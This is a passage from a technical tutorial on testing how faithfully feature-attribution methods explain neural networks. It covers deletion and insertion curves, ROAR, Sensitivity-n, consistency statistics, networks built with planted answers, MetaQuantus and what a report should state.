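A good removal score therefore does not prove that the highlighted time steps contain the signal. The removal scores may still have been right about the networks, because a network can recognise a sudden rise from the moment it begins and ignore the rest. A faithful explanation of such a network would miss most of the signal. Baer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and it may explain why both measures were low for signals that were simple shifts in level.

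### Tables and the area between curves

In a table, a feature is usually the value in one column, and the tester replaces it with the value from a reference row. When the model predicts a quantity such as a house price, the predictions for both rows may be far from zero, and replacing a value can raise or lower the prediction. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) adapted deletion and insertion curves to such models in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*.

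In their version, both tests start from the row $x$ and replace its values one by one until it becomes the reference row $x'$. The insertion test begins with the replacements that should raise the prediction most, and the deletion test begins with those that should lower it most. A straight line between the two end points serves as the comparison. If $\tilde{x}^{(j)}$ is the row after $j$ of $n$ replacements, the area between the curves for insertion is

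$$\text{ABC} = \sum_{j=0}^{n} f\big(\tilde{x}^{(j)}\big) - \frac{n+1}{2}\big(f(x) + f(x')\big).$$

For deletion, the tester subtracts the sum from the line instead, so that a larger area is better in both tests.

Suppose a model values a house at 100. Replacing its floor area with that of the reference house adds 30, replacing its garden adds 5, and replacing its age subtracts 20. These effects add up, so the model values the reference house at 115.

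| Order of replacement | Predictions | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion by signed score: floor area, garden, age | 100, 130, 135, 115 | 50 |
| Deletion by signed score: age, garden, floor area | 100, 80, 85, 115 | 50 |
| Insertion by absolute score: floor area, age, garden | 100, 130, 110, 115 | 25 |

Ranking features by absolute score puts age second because its effect is large, but that effect is in the wrong direction for an insertion test. This ranking halves the area under the curve, even though the scores are correct.

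For an additive model like this one, a random order has an expected area of zero. Interactions between columns can move the expected area away from zero in each test, but Hama and colleagues prove that the insertion and deletion areas under random ordering still add up to zero on average. Their results fit this closely, with random orders in one experiment averaging 3.795 for insertion and −3.797 for deletion. A method with an insertion area of 3.8 in that experiment would have been no better than chance.

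They also show that Shapley values do not always give the order with the largest area. Suppose replacing each of three features alone raises the output by 3, 2 and 1 respectively, but replacing the first two together raises it by 3.5 rather than 5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Replacing the third feature before the second gives a larger area because it delays the negative interaction between the first two. Such reversals cannot happen if the output is an increasing function of a sum of separate effects, as in logistic regression.

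### Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Hama and colleagues compared six attribution methods on house prices in Bangalore and on electron collisions recorded at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best overall. Integrated Gradients did nearly as well and was much faster. The table shows the average areas when each reference row was similar to the row being explained but had a very different prediction.

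| Method | Houses, insertion | Houses, deletion | CERN, insertion | CERN, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 | 17.3 | 15.8 |
| Gradient times input | 0.206 | 0.185 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| Random | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

For each house, Kernel SHAP used 120,000 samples and Integrated Gradients used 500 points along its path. The housing data were a hard case for Integrated Gradients because 36 of the 38 columns were binary, so the path ran through intermediate values such as half a swimming pool. Treating these columns as continuous still worked well.

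The choice of reference row changed the results. When the reference was the average of all CERN collisions, the insertion area for gradient times input rose from 7.6 to 21.6, slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients, while LIME's fell from 17.3 to 11.9. Hama and colleagues had standardised every column, so the average row was all zeros. Gradient times input implicitly measures contributions relative to zero, so its reference happened to match the test's.

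Replacing values one at a time also creates impossible rows. In the CERN data, several columns are calculated from others, so a new momentum can be inconsistent with the recorded energy. One randomly chosen pair of rows had an insertion area above 150 because the model's output changed sharply on the artificial rows between them. Choosing similar rows as references reduces this risk.

The clear advantage over random ordering disappeared under ROAR. Hama and colleagues applied it only to Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, filling the removed columns with averages or the most common value. As they removed more columns and retrained, the prediction error rose in nearly a straight line for both methods, so removing the columns ranked as most important raised the error hardly more than removing the rest. Integrated Gradients even did better than Kernel SHAP on the housing data when they ranked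 columns by absolute score. The difference between absolute and signed scores was small, though they had expected absolute scores to do clearly better because prediction error doesn't depend on the direction of an effect.

These results suggest that either the methods failed to find the important columns, or the retrained models relied on other columns in place of the missing ones. The second explanation is likely for the CERN data, where only eight of the 16 columns are independent. Recursive ROAR, which recalculates the scores after each round of retraining, would be a better test there. For the housing data, the experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

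## Choosing a test, checking its ranking and reporting it

The right test depends on the question, what the tester can access and how much compute they have. When deletion and ROAR disagree, as they did about Kernel SHAP on tabular data, testers should go by deletion if they are auditing the trained model and by ROAR if they want to know which columns a new model could do without.

### Matching the test to the question

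| Question | Test | What the tester needs | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output depend on the top-ranked features? | Deletion, in both orders | Scores and model outputs | One forward pass per image, level and ranking | The fill disrupts the model, or redundancy hides the effect |
| Are the top-ranked features enough for the prediction? | Insertion, sufficiency | Scores and model outputs | The same as deletion | Most of the input is fill |
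| How many features must go before the predicted class changes? | Minimal subset deletion | Scores and model outputs | Up to one forward pass per feature | A narrow lead over another class makes the prediction easy to flip |
| Do the scores predict the size of the effect? | Sensitivity-n, infidelity | Signed scores and model outputs | One forward pass per image and group | The choice of groups decides the winner |
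| Are one model's explanations better than another's? | Normalised AOPC | Scores and outputs for both models | A search for the limits on every input | The search misses the true limits |
| Does the output depend on these features in a model trained to handle missing ones? | F-Fidelity, single-patch deletion | Model weights and training data | One fine-tuning, then forward passes | The fine-tuned copy uses different features |
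| Which features carry information about the label? | ROAR, keep-and-retrain | Training data, training code and scores for every training input | One training per ranking, level and repeat | Mask leakage, and redundancy under ROAR |
| The same, when the data repeat information | Recursive ROAR | The same, plus the attribution method itself | The same, plus new scores every round | Later scores explain a different model |

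Minimal subset deletion, from Gevaert and colleagues, removes features starting with the highest importance score and counts how many it takes to change the predicted class. Ordinary deletion can miss this change because it tracks only the original class's score, which may stay the same while another class's score rises above it.

Limited access can rule out some tests. An outsider with a published heatmap and access to the model's outputs can run deletion, insertion or Sensitivity-n, but not ROAR.

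ROAR takes far more computation than deletion on a fixed model. Suppose a tester ranks features with six attribution methods and two controls, and tests each ranking at five removal levels. Deletion with 1,000 images needs 8 × 5 × 1,000 = 40,000 forward passes, plus 1,000 for the intact images. ROAR with five repeats needs 8 × 5 × 5 = 200 trainings. If each training goes through 50,000 images 30 times, ROAR processes 300 million images, more than 7,000 times as many as deletion, and each also needs a backward pass.

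Sensitivity-n with 100 random groups at each of five sizes needs 500,000 forward passes on the same 1,000 images, but the groups don't depend on the scores, so the tester can reuse the outputs for every ranking. A seventh attribution method would add 25 trainings under ROAR, 5,000 forward passes under deletion, and no forward passes under Sensitivity-n.

These figures exclude the computation needed to produce the importance scores. Integrated Gradients with 50 points along its path needs 50,000 gradient calculations for deletion, and 3 million for ROAR with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images.

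### Agreement across images

The method with the best average may still lose on many individual images. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a statistic from psychological testing, Krippendorff's alpha, to measure how consistent a ranking is from image to image:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings for different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

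They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and ranked four attribution methods separately on each of the 10,000 test images. The table gives alpha for AOPC in both removal orders and for Sensitivity-n with $n = 1$, which is the correlation between pixels' scores and the effect of removing each pixel alone.

| Test | Filled with the mean | Filled with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |
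| AOPC, 20 most relevant pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, 100 most relevant pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, 20 least relevant pixels | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, 100 least relevant pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Including an edge filter in the ranking raised the highest value to 0.48, because its position varied less than those of the real methods.

The average ranking can be right even when alpha is low. With two methods and many images, alpha equals $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of images on which the better method wins. A method that wins on 80% of images has a convincing lead, yet alpha is only 0.36. To reach 0.65, it would have to win on about 90%. Given the values that Tomsett and colleagues found, the method with the best average may not give the best explanation of the next image.

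Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets. Alpha was generally low, and no test was the most consistent on every dataset. They recommend choosing tests with a pilot study. In their ImageNet example, which used 64 images, they dropped every test with an alpha below 0.3. This removes noisy tests but doesn't show that the remaining ones are valid, because a test that always ranked the methods in the same arbitrary order would have an alpha of 1.

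*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing how the network is trained to make the rankings more consistent. A developer who has trained a network in the usual way cannot assume that the resulting ranking applies to it.

### Agreement between tests and between settings

Even rankings based on averages can conflict. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with the mean, gradient times input ranked first if they started with the most relevant pixels, but last if they started with the least relevant. The edge filter, which ignores the model, was among the best in the second case.

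Negative scores seem to explain part of this reversal. Gradient times input gives some pixels negative scores, so removing the least relevant pixels first begins with those that count most against the class. The network's confidence was already above 0.99 on 59% of the test images, so removing evidence against the class could barely raise it. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 0.8, the methods with negative scores did better than random.

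Gevaert and colleagues, by contrast, suggest running only one order to save computation, having found strong negative correlations between the two. A negative correlation indicates agreement here because a low output is good in one order and a high output is good in the other. They also advise choosing one fill in advance, since deletion scores with different fills correlated at 0.69 to 0.87 on ImageNet.

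However, they calculated these correlations across images, for one attribution method at a time, so a high correlation means a method tends to do well on the same images in both versions of the test. The two versions may still rank the methods differently. Blücher and colleagues found that changing the fill moved Integrated Gradients from first place to last. Running both orders and at least two fills is therefore worth the extra computation.

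Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ranked eight attribution methods on 13 combinations of network and dataset, using both removal orders, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the rankings. They call a correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What differs between the two rankings | Comparisons with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
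| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order | 0 of 9 |

This is a strict standard for eight methods, because swapping the first and fourth lowers the correlation between two otherwise identical rankings to 0.79. But some changes were much larger, such as layer-wise relevance propagation coming last on one ImageNet network and doing far better on two others. ROAD, which fills pixels from their neighbours, was no more consistent. Duan and colleagues tried it in four cases and found no strong correlation between any two. The ranking stayed nearly the same at different stages of a single training run, though, so a tester probably doesn't need to repeat the comparison after every small update to a network.

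They combine all 26 rankings into one leaderboard, Meta-Rank, based on how often each method outranks each of the others. Gradient times input came first, just ahead of Integrated Gradients, and deconvolution came last. They expect varied cases to help neutralise missingness bias. That can only happen if the bias favours different methods in different cases, but all six of their networks are convolutional, the type in which Jain and colleagues found severe bias.

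A leaderboard is also a weak basis for choosing a method for a particular network. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found that DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, which takes less compute, on 60% to 80% of the images in most tests. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT won on the majority of images, so someone who chose DeepSHAP for digits because of the ImageNet result would use more compute and get worse scores on most images.

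Some tests agree because they work in similar ways. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), tests that remove pixels step by step and tests that correlate scores with outputs tended to rank attribution methods alike, and the paper warns of selection bias when researchers choose only related tests. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of document-processing models, reports strong Spearman correlations between AOPC, faithfulness correlation and sufficiency, and moderate ones, about 0.5 to 0.65, between Sensitivity-n and the other faithfulness tests. Two tests did not correlate with the rest.

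Agreement between tests is better evidence when the tests have different weaknesses. Two deletion tests that use black patches may agree because the patches cause the same distribution shift in both. That explanation is less likely if a method also does well with a realistic fill and in a test on a fine-tuned model.

### Networks with planted answers

Agreement cannot establish that a ranking is correct, so some researchers build cases in which they know the answer. Artificial data alone are not enough, because a network may ignore features that were designed to be relevant. In one experiment in *AttributionLab*, a network learned to classify artificial images with 100% accuracy using only the objects near the edges, although the designers had also put relevant objects in the centre.

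*AttributionLab* therefore sets the network's weights by hand as well. Each image contains patches of several colours on a plain background, and the task is to name the patch colour that covers the most pixels. The network detects an exact colour value $N$ with two simple functions of the pixel's value $v$:

$$I_{>i}(v) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(v - i) - \text{ReLU}(v - i - 1)\big), \qquad I_N(v) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(v) - I_{>N}(v)\big).$$

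For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(v)$ is 1 if $v$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N(v)$ is 1 only if $v = N$. A pixel has the right colour if its red, green and blue values all match. Later layers count the matching pixels and use the count as the logit for that colour's class. Every pixel in the coloured patches therefore matters, and all of them matter equally.

In the easier setting, the network responds only to the colours it was built to detect. In the harder one, extra channels respond to unfamiliar colours and feed into the count through random connections. This imitates how a trained network behaves unpredictably when a fill looks unlike its training data. For each test, the table gives Spearman's correlation between the test's ranking of the attribution methods and a ranking based on how well the methods' scores match the relevant pixels.

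| Test | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |

All three tests did worse in the harder setting, where the network differed only in its response to unfamiliar colours. This is direct evidence that distribution shift can distort a ranking. Insertion worsened the most, possibly because it starts from an image that is all fill.

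The attribution methods were also sensitive to unfamiliar colours. Integrated Gradients passed the paper's accuracy threshold when its reference image had the true background colour, a very dark grey (20 out of 255 in each channel). It failed with a black reference, which is hard to tell from that grey by eye.

These correlations don't measure how well the tests work on a trained network, because the designers chose how strongly the extra channels would disturb the output, and a real network may react more or less. The counting task may also favour Sensitivity-n, because each pixel contributes to the logit separately, without the interactions that cause trouble for that test. The paper acknowledges that its networks don't fully resemble trained ones, and it covers no transformers. If a test fails here, testers should look for the same weakness elsewhere, but success on a network this simple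 is weak evidence that it works on a ResNet-50.

### MetaQuantus

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, evaluate tests without knowing which explanations are correct. In their framework, MetaQuantus, a test should have noise resilience, meaning that its results barely change after a disturbance too small to affect the model's prediction. It should also have adversary reactivity, meaning that its results change clearly after a disturbance large enough to alter the prediction.

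1. Run the removal test on the original images and model.
2. Add slight noise to the images, recalculate the explanations and repeat the test several times.
3. Repeat step 2 with heavy noise.
4. Do the same with noise in the model's weights instead of the images.
5. Check whether the results have shifted, using a statistical test, and whether the attribution methods keep their places after slight noise and get worse results after heavy noise.
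6. Average the four resulting numbers, each between 0 and 1, into one score.

On ImageNet, pixel flipping scored 0.70 and faithfulness correlation 0.48. They differed most in how much the ranking of three attribution methods stayed the same under slight noise. About 71% of the places were unchanged with pixel flipping, compared with about a third with faithfulness correlation, which is the share expected from two unrelated rankings. Some of that instability may come from the random groups that faithfulness correlation draws. If so, drawing more groups would help.

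The overall scores are harder to interpret. One of the four numbers is an average p-value, which should be high after slight noise. But p-values average only about 0.5 if the noise has no systematic effect. A nearly ideal test would therefore score about 0.88 rather than 1, so 0.70 is better than it looks.

Adversary reactivity is also a questionable requirement for a faithfulness test. When heavy noise is added to a network's weights, the attribution method explains the damaged network and may do so accurately. A good test should then give the explanation a good score, but MetaQuantus would count that score as a failure of the test. Hedström and colleagues state that their framework can establish only whether a test is reliable, since checking whether it measures faithfulness would require knowing the correct explanations.

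### What a report must state

Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no standard protocol, so a reader cannot reconstruct a test from its name. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) makes the same point about deletion and insertion, whose results can change with the replacement value, the regions and the order of removal.

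Attribution scores also depend on choices made in the attribution method. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist built around five of them: how the method defines the output when features are absent, which reference it uses, what path it follows from the reference to the input, how it samples altered inputs, and what rule it uses to pass scores back through a network. The table below applies the same approach to removal tests, with entries for an invented study.

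| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and inputs | Exact model, number of inputs and how they were selected | Public ResNet-50, 1,000 random validation images |
| Attribution method | Reference, settings, random seed and use of signs | Integrated Gradients, black reference, 50 points, signed scores |
| Target output | Logit or probability, predicted or true class | Logit of the predicted class |
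| Feature unit | Size of the unit and how pixel scores combine | Patches of 16 by 16 pixels, scores added up |
| Replacement value | The exact fill, and any alternatives | Dataset mean, repeated with a blur |
| Order | Direction, and whether scores are recalculated | Both directions, scores calculated once |
| Levels | Amounts removed and the formula for the summary | 10% to 50% in steps of 10, average of the five drops |
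| Adaptation | Any retraining or fine-tuning, and the masks used | None |
| Controls | Every ranking made without the model | Random patches, one random block, edge filter |
| Repeats | What was repeated and how often | Five random orders per image |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for differences between methods | 95% interval and share of images won |

Settings and seeds belong on the list because they can change an explanation considerably. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, ran LIME on the same image with different random seeds and got different heatmaps. Across 1,735 ImageNet images, changing the settings of several methods also changed the deletion and insertion scores of individual explanations, but this variation wasn't visible in the dataset averages and so wouldn't appear in a report that gives only averages.

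Authors should also report how their results change when they vary a debatable choice. For example, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates attribution methods on 1,000 images with two replacement choices and measures how much the scores depend on them. If the retraining or image tests favour a method with smooth masks, authors should also report the masks' total variation.

The reported uncertainty should be that of the difference between two methods on the same images. Suppose one method's AOPC is higher by 0.02 on average over 1,000 images, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error is $0.25/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.008$, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.036. The average advantage is probably real. But if the differences are roughly normally distributed, the better method scores higher on only about 53% of the images, and a method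 that needs less computation may be the sensible choice. This is why Gevaert and colleagues recommend reporting the share of images on which each method scores higher alongside a significance test.

In a retraining test, adding test images does not remove the variation between training runs. Suppose two methods are each run five times, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between runs. The 95% interval for the difference between their averages is then about 0.7 points either way, so a lead of 0.5 points would not establish which method is better. Publishing the results for every run and image lets readers calculate such intervals and check whether the ranking holds for the kind of input they care about.
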